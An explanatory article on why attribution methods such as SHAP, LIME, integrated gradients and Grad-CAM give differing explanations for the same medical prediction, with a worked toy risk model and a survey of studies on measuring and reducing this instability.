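# Choosing among several explanations from one method for the same medical prediction

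## One prediction, one method, several explanations

Machine-learning models in medicine estimate the chance of an outcome such as sepsis or cancer from a patient's records or images. Many are too complex for anyone to see why a given patient scored high, so developers add an attribution method, which gives each input (a laboratory value, a region of a scan, a word in the notes) a score, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to that prediction. Clinicians usually see the result as a short ranked list or a heatmap. Applying the same method twice to the same model, patient and prediction can produce substantively different explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this explanation multiplicity. There is no accepted rule for choosing among them.

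In an illustrative case, an early-warning model puts a patient's risk of deterioration at 0.80 and triggers an alert. The patient has raised lactate (which builds up when tissues run short of oxygen), low blood pressure and raised creatinine (a sign of struggling kidneys). One run of SHAP, a common attribution method, gives lactate 0.50 and the other two findings 0.10 each. A second run uses the same patient data and model but a different seed, the number that fixes the calculation's random draws. It ranks blood pressure first with 0.40, followed by lactate with 0.20 and creatinine with 0.10.

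A clinician who sees lactate ranked first might repeat the measurement and look for an infection. If blood pressure is ranked first, the same clinician might check the drug chart first, look for bleeding and consider giving fluids. A careful clinician would check all three findings anyway, and with three inputs the harm is probably small. But if the model has forty inputs and the screen shows only three, the finding ranked first in one explanation may not appear in the other.

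The leading inputs also affect whether the clinician believes the alert. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a doctor who receives a prediction of flu along with the symptoms for it (sneezing, headache) and against it (no fatigue), and who accepts or rejects the prediction after comparing those reasons with her own knowledge. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes the same use in oncology, where explanations help physicians notice that a model relies on an artefact. If the reasons change on a rerun, the clinician's decision to accept or reject the prediction might change too.

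The effect also occurs with real medical data. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, trained a small neural network on a breast cancer dataset of 699 cases, picked one test case at random and explained it ten times with LIME, another attribution method. On average, 58 per cent of the attributes listed in a pair of runs appeared in only one of the two. For a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on the same data, the figure was 9 per cent, so the amount of instability depends heavily on the model. They tested only one case per dataset, which is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Zafar and Khan also argue that such instability makes medical staff lose trust in the method, which sounds right, though their experiments involved no clinicians.

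### A model small enough to work by hand

The example of the patient with raised lactate uses an invented model. Its weights were not fitted to data, and nobody should use them in patient care. The model has three inputs, raised lactate (L), low blood pressure (B) and raised creatinine (C), each equal to 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not.

Risk = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.10B + 0.10C + 0.30LB

The alert fires when the risk is 0.30 or more. The patient has all three findings, so the risk is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.80. The last term adds 0.30 only when lactate and blood pressure are both abnormal, and most of the difficulty in explaining this prediction comes from deciding which of the two to credit for it.

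### How four methods produce attributions

**LIME** approximates the complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of one patient. As Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, the software makes thousands of altered copies of the patient by switching off randomly chosen inputs, runs the model on every copy and fits a short linear formula to the outputs. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. Copies closer to the patient count for more in the fit, with weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a copy's distance from the patient and σ is the neighbourhood width. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, trace LIME's instability to the random sampling of copies. The user also chooses the width, the number of copies, the number of inputs the formula may keep and, for an image, how the software cuts it into patches. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the distance weighting to make LIME fairly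 robust to sampling noise, but the breast cancer result is hard to reconcile with that, at least for that network and case.

**SHAP** borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff. The attribution of input i is its Shapley value:

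φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep the patient's values and all others take values from the reference, which stands in for "absent". The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the model's output when i is added, taken over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time.

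For the invented patient, the reference is a person with no abnormal findings, whose risk is 0.10. If lactate enters before blood pressure, lactate adds 0.20 to the risk and blood pressure then adds 0.40 (its own 0.10 plus the joint 0.30). If blood pressure enters first, it adds 0.10 and lactate then adds 0.50. Each case covers three of the six orderings, and creatinine adds 0.10 in all of them. Averaging over the orderings gives Shapley values of 0.35 for lactate, 0.25 for blood pressure and 0.10 for creatinine. They sum to 0.70, the difference between the patient's risk of 0.80 and the reference's 0.10.

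Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive division with three properties. The attributions account for the whole output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Explanation multiplicity still occurs in practice. The exact sum needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups for each input, more than half a million when there are 20 inputs, so general-purpose SHAP software works from a sample. The two runs for the patient with the alert each drew a single ordering, a sample far too small for real use but one that makes the mechanism easy to see. The proof also assumes a fixed choice of how to fill in absent inputs. The software often fills them from about a hundred randomly chosen records, and Hwang and colleagues found that redrawing those records can change which inputs rank highest,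 even for confident predictions.

**Integrated gradients** is a method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly with the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from a reference x′ to the patient x and add up how sensitive the output F is to each input along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

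The fraction α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the patient. With the all-zero reference, the invented patient again gets 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10, if we allow a yes-or-no finding to be partly present along the path. Nothing in the calculation is random, but the user chooses the reference and the number of steps used to approximate the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the two predictions. With a single step, taken at the patient's own values, the invented model gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. These add up to 1.00 instead of 0.70, so the check reveals the error. The check cannot show which reference to use, and that choice can change the attributions a good deal. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the reference for a network that grades diabetic eye disease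 from retinal photographs, but noted that for ordinary photographs an image of pure noise represents absence just as well.

**Grad-CAM** makes heatmaps for convolutional networks, image models that pass a picture through successive layers of small filters. Each layer yields feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map Aᵏ by the average sensitivity of the class score y to its Z cells, add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

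wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,  heatmap = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

This method also involves no randomness once the network and image are fixed. The main setting is the choice of layer. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer and show that the heatmap locates objects progressively worse at shallower layers. Setting negative values to zero is also a choice. Leaving that step out raised the error in locating objects from about 60 to 75 per cent on a benchmark of everyday photographs. The heatmap is also coarse. In the networks they tested, it had 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretched over the whole image, so a very small lesion could be lost within one cell.

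### Disagreement between methods and between models

Hwang and colleagues distinguish explanation multiplicity from two better-known problems. One is that different attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, because that input sets the minimum, while the Shapley calculation assigns half to each. Both results are correct by their own definitions, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either is somewhat subjective. This kind of disagreement can arise without an error in either calculation, because the methods measure different things.

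Models of similar accuracy can also reach the same prediction in different ways. Selvaraju and colleagues trained two networks to tell doctors from nurses, one on gender-biased image-search results and one on a more balanced set. Both correctly labelled a nurse in one photograph, but the first network's heatmap highlighted her face and the second's highlighted her short sleeves. The two networks weren't equally good overall, since the second generalised better. The heatmaps differed because the networks did, and someone choosing between the networks would want to know that.

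When the model stays fixed, a change in the ranking gives no such information, because the model computed the same thing both times. Hwang and colleagues define explanation multiplicity broadly enough to include retraining. The narrower sense, limited to one trained model and one method, fits the clinician's situation better because the hospital uses one model and the alert has already fired.

### Stability, faithfulness and clinical plausibility

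People judge candidate explanations by their stability, faithfulness and clinical plausibility. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone repeats the calculation or alters the input slightly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. For attributions, faithfulness means that the scores match what the model used. Clinical plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with medical knowledge or with what clinicians expect.

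An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Software that ranked creatinine first for every patient would be perfectly stable but would wrongly explain the invented model's prediction for this patient. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. If a model had learned from that number, an explanation that ranked the ID first would be entirely faithful to the model, even though it would look absurd to a doctor.

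Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the reverse, a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights wouldn't reflect anything the model did. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, say, a judge relies on it, and the same warning applies in a hospital ward with little change.

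### Why there is no answer key

A biopsy or a few months of follow-up can often settle whether a diagnosis was right, but there is no equivalent check for an attribution. A radiologist can outline a tumour, but the outline shows what a model ought to use, which may not be what it did use. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude such human labels from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude human judgement, arguing that anyone who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations wouldn't need them.

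An odd-looking explanation may therefore reflect a fault in either the model or the attribution method, and looking at it doesn't show which, as Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same problem with every empirical test they could think of, so they argued for their method from axioms. Yet Nauta and colleagues found 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and about one in three offered only hand-picked examples as evidence.

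Opacity is only part of the difficulty. The invented model is fully visible, and 0.30 of the patient's risk depends on lactate and blood pressure together. SHAP divides that 0.30 equally between them, which is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the formula could confirm that the split is correct.

When explanations differ because of chance, the lack of a known correct answer matters less. With the method, the reference and the other settings fixed, each finding has an exact SHAP value. Those values here are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10, and the two single-ordering runs estimate them poorly. Averaging more orderings would bring the two runs' estimates closer together. More computing won't resolve differences caused by a changed setting, since each explanation may be an accurate answer to a different question.

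## Measuring how much the explanation changes from run to run

Comparing explanations from repeated runs of the attribution method that differ only in the seed shows how much of the disagreement is due to chance. The model, the patient and every other setting stay fixed. Five runs give ten pairs to compare.

Some settings are easy to overlook. When LIME explains an image, the software has to cut the picture into the same patches every time, or the runs will score different regions. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) fixes the patches when it measures LIME's consistency on document images. SHAP software usually makes two random draws, first of the reference rows (the past patients who supply the reference values) and then of the groups of inputs to switch on and off. The seed may control only the first draw. Hwang and colleagues report that in Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version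 of the method, the seed had no effect on the draw of groups when the software used only a sample of them. A quick check is to run the software twice with the same seed. If the two answers differ, some of the randomness is outside the user's control.

### Distances, short lists and rankings

The Euclidean distance between two explanations φ and φ′ is the square root of the summed squared differences between their attributions:

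D = √Σᵢ(φᵢ − φ′ᵢ)²

Between the two single-ordering runs for the invented patient, the attributions for lactate and blood pressure each differ by 0.30, so D is 0.42. This is large for attributions that add up to 0.70.

Clinicians mostly see a short list, though, and a small distance can go with a completely different list. Imagine a model with six laboratory values. One run gives sodium, potassium and urea 0.06 each and albumin, bilirubin and platelets 0.05 each, and the next run gives the reverse. D is only 0.024, yet the two top-three lists have nothing in common. The top-k Jaccard distance picks this up:

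J = 1 − (inputs in both top-k lists) / (inputs in either list)

For two lists of k = 3 entries, the Jaccard distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, depending on whether none, one, two or all three entries differ. Here it is 1 because all three entries differ.

Measures based on the angle between two explanations have the same weakness as Euclidean distance. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 between a fixed SHAP explanation and 30 resampled ones. A mean that high isn't necessarily reassuring, because the cosine similarity in the six-value example is even higher, at 0.98.

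The Jaccard distance ignores order within the list. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account and gives the top places the most weight:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pˡ⁻¹Aₗ + pᵈA_d

Here d is the number of inputs, the sum runs over l from 1 to d, and Aₗ is the share of their first l inputs that the two rankings have in common. Hwang and colleagues set p to 1 − 1/d and report 1 − RBO, which is 0 for identical rankings. With three inputs, swapping the first two gives 0.33 and swapping the last two gives 0.11. Spearman's rank correlation, which *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* averages over all pairs of runs, is 0.5 for either swap. RBO is the better measure for a clinician who acts on the first entry, because it gives more weight to changes at the top of the ranking.

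### How redrawing the reference rows can reverse the order

In the invented model, a different draw of reference rows can change the leading input. Suppose that 75 per cent of patients have no abnormal finding, 25 per cent have raised lactate only, and the software draws its reference rows at random from these patients.

Against a row with no findings, lactate gets 0.35, blood pressure 0.25 and creatinine 0.10, as before. Against a row with raised lactate, the patient and the reference don't differ in lactate, so lactate gets nothing. Blood pressure then gets its own 0.10 plus the whole joint 0.30, which makes 0.40. SHAP averages over the rows, so if a share s of them has raised lactate, the attributions are:

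L = 0.35(1 − s)

B = 0.25(1 − s) + 0.40s = 0.25 + 0.15s

C = 0.10

Lactate and blood pressure are tied at s = 0.20. The whole population has s = 0.25, which gives lactate 0.2625 and blood pressure 0.2875, so blood pressure leads slightly. (Lactate led in the earlier calculation because the reference was a person with no findings, which made it a different question.) A random sample of rows can easily contain fewer than 20 per cent with raised lactate, which puts lactate ahead.

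| Reference rows drawn | Lactate leads | Tie | Blood pressure leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.5% of runs | 19% | 58.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| 1,000 | almost never | almost never | almost always |

These figures follow from the binomial distribution. Two runs have 100 rows each, with raised lactate in 19 rows of one and 25 rows of the other. The runs are only 0.02 apart in Euclidean distance, but they rank different findings first.

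### What Hwang and colleagues found in repeated runs of SHAP

Hwang and colleagues used four datasets in their main experiments, three of which concern income or credit. The only medical one, Diabetes, has 392 patients and eight inputs, such as glucose and body mass index. The researchers trained five kinds of model on each dataset, from single decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. They then explained every case in a held-out fifth of the data (79 patients for Diabetes) five times, with 100 reference rows per run.

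To judge whether a disagreement was large, they compared it with artificial ones. For distances, they twice spread a total attribution of 0.4 randomly over the inputs, around the same average pattern, and calculated the typical distance between the two results. For rankings, they shuffled one ranking twice in a way that favoured small changes and averaged the distance between the shuffled versions. They repeated each calculation with several parameter values and used the lowest result as the threshold.

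With randomly drawn reference rows, almost no pair of runs exceeded the distance threshold on any dataset. But for the FT-Transformer's top-three lists, 30 per cent of pairs exceeded the Jaccard threshold on Diabetes, 28 per cent on German Credit, 24 per cent on the income data and 49 per cent on Give Me Some Credit, a large set of loan records.

Part of this gap comes from the thresholds. With eight inputs, the formula for the distance threshold gives about 0.12 at its lowest, five times the distance in the six-value example, where the entire top three changed. The Jaccard threshold was below 0.5, so a single replaced entry was enough to exceed it. The 30 per cent for Diabetes is therefore the share of pairs whose top-three lists differed by at least one entry. That is still a lot for a list a doctor is supposed to act on, and it's easier to understand than a comparison with random shuffles.

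The leading input was steadier on Diabetes. It changed at least once in five runs for 11 per cent of the patients (9 of 79), and it differed in 6 per cent of all pairs. On Give Me Some Credit the figures were 68 and 43 per cent. The Diabetes model has only eight inputs, which is few by hospital standards, so changes may not be mostly confined to the lower ranks in larger models. Hwang and colleagues ran a supplementary experiment on heart-rhythm records from 420 patients, with 278 inputs each. The leading input changed at least once for more than half of the 84 test patients, and the top-three lists differed in 78 to 84 per cent of pairs. The software also limited each explanation to ten inputs, so the number of inputs in the model may not be the only cause. The heart-rhythm results are probably a better guide than the Diabetes ones for a ward model with dozens of laboratory values.

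Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions, but for several models on Give Me Some Credit they were less stable for the confident ones. One applicant in the German Credit data had a predicted probability of 0.94 of being a bad risk, yet the top three inputs differed between every pair of the five runs, and no input made the top three in more than three runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that when many inputs have similar, small attributions, slight fluctuations can reorder them. This fits the six-value example, but they didn't test whether it causes the instability.

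They also tried choosing the reference rows more carefully. Compress then explain picks rows that together resemble the full training data. On Diabetes it didn't help with the leading input, which changed for 12 of the 79 patients instead of 9. K-Means sorts the training data into clusters and uses the cluster centres as the reference. It made the explanations much more stable, but they often differed from the explanation that used all the training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, K-Means gave a different top three from the full data in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent for randomly drawn rows. Across the five kinds of model, the K-Means figure was 78 to 90 per cent.

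These are credit data, and the cluster centres arguably define their own reference. Even so, someone who tested only for stability would choose K-Means and might not notice that the list had changed.

### Retraining the model

Retraining the model with a new seed can also change the explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared this effect with that of redrawing the reference rows, varying one seed at a time. Retraining generally changed explanations more than redrawing did on the two small datasets, Diabetes and German Credit, but less on the two datasets with about 45,000 records each. This may be because a small dataset leaves more room for different models to fit it. Many clinical datasets are also small.

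In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks in sets of 100, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the training data or only the dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). They compared the attributions of similarly accurate networks wherever two of them predicted the same class for the same example. The attributions could still rank different features highest. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap. One of the attribution methods, integrated gradients, has no random draws, so its disagreements must come from the networks. None of the datasets was medical; they contain spoken letters, handwritten digits, waveforms and everyday pictures.

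If a hospital retrains its model, it therefore has to measure stability again, even if the accuracy hasn't moved.

Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, argues that clinicians can trust an explanation only if it still holds when the model changes. He trained five kinds of model on 615 records and found that the SHAP rankings of the tree-based ones agreed closely, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. This agreement is useful evidence that the markers carry information about liver disease, but it doesn't explain why the model in use flagged a particular patient.

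### Testing whether a ranking is settled

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a measure that shows which entries on a list a clinician can rely on, which an average distance doesn't. They explain the same case many times, estimate the distribution of each input's attributions and calculate how much the distributions overlap. The resulting separation is 0 if two inputs have identical distributions and 1 if their distributions don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked inputs that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9. If the attributions follow bell curves of equal width, two inputs' average attributions must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart to meet this threshold.

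Conti and colleagues ran each attribution method 50 times on 50 cases from each of four datasets, including Diabetes and Heart Disease. On Diabetes, SHAP gave practically the same attributions every time, and its ranking stayed stable further down the list than LIME's for every patient. Results were more mixed on Heart Disease. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's ranking was stable further down for 64 per cent of the patients and LIME's for 26 per cent, with ties for the rest. The choice of threshold affects all of these results, and Conti and colleagues say that no single value suits every use. The number of runs mattered less, since five usually gave similar results.

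The Diabetes result seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues, who saw the top three change in 30 per cent of pairs, but the two teams probably varied different things. Hwang and colleagues drew new reference rows for each run. Conti and colleagues gave SHAP and LIME the same reference data, and if those data also stayed the same from run to run, only the sampling of input groups could vary. With eight inputs there are 256 groups, so the software can go through all of them instead of sampling. The models also differed. A report that SHAP is stable on some dataset is hard to interpret without knowing whether the reference rows were redrawn.

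Another approach is to keep sampling until the ranking is settled. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, do this for SHAP. The user chooses how many top inputs to identify, K, and an acceptable chance of error, α. The algorithm samples until it has found the K most important inputs with probability 1 − α, concentrating on inputs whose order is still in doubt. In one example, marital status was so far ahead of the other inputs that the initial 100 samples were enough to rank it. The total number of samples was similar to the SHAP software's default.

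One of their two algorithms, the one based on Kernel SHAP, did not always finish, which can indicate that two features are tied. For example, if exactly 20 per cent of the invented population had raised lactate, lactate and blood pressure would both get 0.28. No amount of sampling would then put them in a stable order, and the correct result to report would be a tie.

Even a settled ranking can be wrong about the model, as Conti and colleagues point out.

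### LIME and its repairs

Researchers tried to fix LIME's instability well before most of this work on SHAP. Zafar and Khan, whose breast cancer experiment showed how much LIME's lists can change, removed the random sampling altogether. Their deterministic version, DLIME, groups the training data into clusters of similar cases, finds the cluster that best matches the patient and fits the linear formula to the real cases in it. They developed it for computer-aided diagnosis and tested it on medical data. Running DLIME again gives the same explanation, but not necessarily an accurate one. Someone has to choose the number of clusters, and changing that number could change the explanation. The cluster may also be small or contain patients who aren't much like this one.

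Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, kept the sampling and measured its effects. Their Variables Stability Index measures how consistently repeated runs select the same inputs, and their Coefficients Stability Index measures how similar each input's coefficients are across runs. Separate indices are useful because LIME might select lactate every time but give it very different weights. In OptiLIME, Visani and colleagues then adjusted the neighbourhood width. A wider neighbourhood makes LIME more stable because more of the altered copies count in the fit, but the formula then describes the model less well close to the patient. They also tested the procedure on a medical dataset.

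A method that scores well on these indices for one model may not score well for another. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) applied the first index to two kinds of model across a range of business-process datasets. LIME's scores for the two models were only loosely correlated (about 0.43), whereas SHAP's were more consistent. The breast cancer experiment had a similar result.

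*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, still warns that LIME's explanations can change from run to run. As a safeguard, Alalawi compares LIME's top five inputs with SHAP's. The two lists shared between one and four inputs. Without repeated LIME runs, it's hard to say how much of the mismatch comes from real differences between the methods and how much from LIME's variation between runs.

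### Small changes in the patient's data

So far the patient's data have stayed exactly the same. The data can also change slightly, for example when a laboratory repeats a measurement or a scanner adds noise. Stability under these changes needs a separate test, because the model receives a different input and may really be using it differently.

Suppose the invented patient's lactate is just above the cut-off, and a repeat sample comes out just below it. L drops from 1 to 0 and the risk falls to 0.30, which still triggers the alert. With the all-zero reference, the attributions change from 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10 to 0, 0.10 and 0.10. The explanation changes substantially even though the alert does not. Both explanations are correct for their own samples, and an unchanged explanation would have been wrong for the second.

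In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared heatmaps before and after altering skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They lowered the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle noise, all of which can happen to hospital images. One measure they used was the structural similarity index, which runs from 0 for very different images to 1 for identical ones. When they lowered the contrast of the skin images, a network called ConvNeXt was still 93 per cent accurate, but the similarity of its Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged only 0.60. For another network, ResNet50, accuracy fell from 91 to 90 per cent and the similarity was 0.92. Grad-CAM involves no randomness, so rerunning it on the same image would not have revealed these differences.

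The effect of compression is harder to interpret. Compression reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 77 per cent, so the network was clearly responding to the images differently, and one would expect the heatmaps to change. Accuracy across the test set stayed stable when contrast was lowered, but that doesn't prove the network treated each image as before. Results like these show that a heatmap is sensitive to image quality, but not whether the attribution method or the network is responsible.

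The choice of measure also affects which method looks best. Among the methods for convolutional networks, Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM, was the most robust to this kind of noise when measured by structural similarity and by whether the highlighted regions stayed in the same place. SmoothGrad was the most robust when measured by Euclidean distance. For a radiologist deciding where to look, the position of the highlighted region probably matters most.

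### Removing differences caused by chance

When only the random seed differs between runs, the remedy is to do more of the calculation, or all of it where possible. For models built from decision trees, a version of SHAP called TreeExplainer uses the trees' structure to compute Shapley values exactly, without sampling groups of inputs. Alalawi used TreeExplainer for three of his models and Kernel SHAP for the other two, with 30 K-Means cluster centres as the reference. Hwang and colleagues' findings suggest that these Kernel SHAP explanations might look stable on a rerun but still differ from explanations that use the full data as the reference.

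With few inputs, an exact calculation is often possible for other models too. Alalawi's data have 492 training patients and 12 inputs, which make 4,096 groups. Combining every group with every patient takes about two million predictions per explanation, which is manageable for a simple model such as logistic regression. The random draws of reference rows and of groups both have to be dealt with. When Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training patients in Diabetes as reference rows and went through all 256 groups, the disagreement between runs fell to practically zero. On German Credit, with 16 inputs, they used all the training data but only a sample of the groups, and the top three still changed in about 9 to 13 per cent of pairs for the neural networks.

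Where an exact calculation would take too long, a larger sample helps. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 reference rows reduced the share of pairs with a changed top three from 49 to 19 per cent. The improvement is slow because chance error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many rows. The computing time is moderate for a single patient. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 loan cases once, or roughly ten seconds per case. At that rate, ten runs for one patient would take less than two minutes, which is acceptable for most purposes, though perhaps not for a screen that has to update immediately.

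Averaging several runs with identical settings has the same effect. For the invented patient, averaging ten runs with 100 reference rows each gives the same result as a single run with all 1,000 rows, and lactate then almost never ranks first. The spread of the separate runs also shows whether the order is stable. Averaging runs with different settings, however, mixes answers to different questions.

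Fixing the seed is useful because it lets other people reproduce the result, but it doesn't remove the error. With 100 reference rows, about one seed in ten still puts lactate first.

Nobody should rerun the method and keep the explanation they like best. A developer who expects lactate to rank first, and reruns the software with new seeds until it does, will need about ten attempts on average. The resulting explanation will put the top two findings in the wrong order for the developer's chosen reference, even though it will look sensible to clinicians and anyone with the seed can reproduce it exactly.

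## Settings that change the question an explanation answers

Drawing more samples brings SHAP's attributions closer to fixed values, but those values depend on the reference the prediction is compared with. Two explanations that use different references can differ and both be correct, because they explain different comparisons.

Comparing the invented patient with a patient who has no abnormal findings gives attributions of 0.35 for lactate, 0.25 for blood pressure and 0.10 for creatinine. Comparing the invented patient with one whose only abnormal finding is raised lactate gives 0 for lactate, 0.40 for blood pressure and 0.10 for creatinine. The second set adds up to 0.50 instead of 0.70 because the patient with raised lactate already has a risk of 0.30.

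Comparing the patient with one who has no findings answers the question "Why is this patient at higher risk than someone whose results are normal?", which a doctor called to a general ward would probably ask. Comparing the patient with the raised-lactate patient answers "Of the patients with raised lactate, why is this one in more danger?" A doctor with five such patients might ask that when deciding whom to see first. Lactate doesn't help with that decision, so zero is the right attribution there, but it would badly mislead the doctor on the general ward.

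| Reference patient | Reference risk | Lactate | Blood pressure | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abnormal finding | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Raised lactate only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Raised creatinine only | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the creatinine has been high for years because of kidney disease, the bottom row could describe the same patient yesterday. The question is then "What has changed since yesterday?"

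*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects this to a finding from the social sciences that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen. An explanation therefore always answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is the reference. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, interpret attributions in the same way and show that an explanation against many reference rows is the average of the explanations against each row.

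That average can be misread. Suppose the reference is an intensive care unit where 80 per cent of patients have only low blood pressure and the rest have no finding. The invented patient's attributions become 0.47 for lactate, 0.10 for creatinine and 0.05 for blood pressure. Blood pressure comes last because most patients on the unit also have low blood pressure, but the model still relies heavily on it. Merrick and Taly give a similar example with a model that recommends a job applicant only if he is male and lifts well. For a man who lifts well, Kernel SHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, because 90 per cent of the applicants are men and only half lift well. If the reference contains every combination of the two features equally often, each feature gets 0.375.

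### What the uniqueness proof leaves open

Lundberg and Lee's proof that Shapley values are unique doesn't rule all this out, because it starts from a payoff v(S) for every group of inputs. A model doesn't come with these payoffs, so someone has to decide what its output is when some inputs are absent. Sundararajan and Najmi point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that researchers have made this decision in many ways, and they call the uniqueness result meaningless because the resulting values differ so much. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) adds the missing condition to the theorem, which holds for a given simplification function. This function is a rule for turning a list of present and absent inputs into a complete set of values that the model can run on.

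Sundararajan and Najmi also found a gap in the original proof. The three properties that Lundberg and Lee list are not enough, because a rule that always added blood pressure before lactate would satisfy them too. That rule would give 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10 every time. A symmetry condition, which requires two inputs with the same role to get the same attribution, rules it out, and the 2025 proof includes one. The gap is easy to close and does not affect the attributions. The choice of v is a more serious problem because no theorem can determine it.

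### Whether absent inputs keep their usual correlations

Even when everyone agrees on the reference patients, there are two common ways to use them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call them interventional and observational. The interventional version is the one used for the invented model so far. It fills in absent inputs from any reference row, whether or not the row resembles the patient. The observational version averages only over people who match the patient on the inputs in S:

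v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose 80 per cent of the reference population has no abnormal finding, and the other 20 per cent has all three findings and breathes fast. The model does not use breathing rate. The average risk is 0.24, so the attributions must add up to 0.56.

The interventional version gives lactate 0.28, blood pressure 0.20, creatinine 0.08 and breathing rate 0. In the observational version, any one of the four findings is enough to place the patient in the sick 20 per cent, so whichever finding enters first raises the expected risk to 0.80 and the rest add nothing. Averaged over the orderings, each finding, including breathing rate, gets 0.14.

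This also happens with real data. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in an American health survey, using a linear model with age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs. Body mass index was not in the model, and the interventional version gave it no credit. When they included it in the observational calculation, it received credit because it is correlated with the model's inputs, and the importance of those inputs fell.

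Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of ten inputs, yet the observational version also gave credit to the other seven. They calculated it directly from the training records, where a patient's value for a continuous measurement may not exactly match any other patient's. When they added a tiny amount of noise, every value became unique and all ten inputs got identical attributions. Treating nearby values as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close values must be to count as a match.

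Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend the interventional version for someone who wants to know what a particular model used, which they call being "true to the model". They tested this on loan applications by setting each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional rankings.

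The observational version did better when the aim was to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. (A model that spreads its weights over correlated genes did about as well with interventional attributions, and took seconds to fit instead of six hours of computing.)

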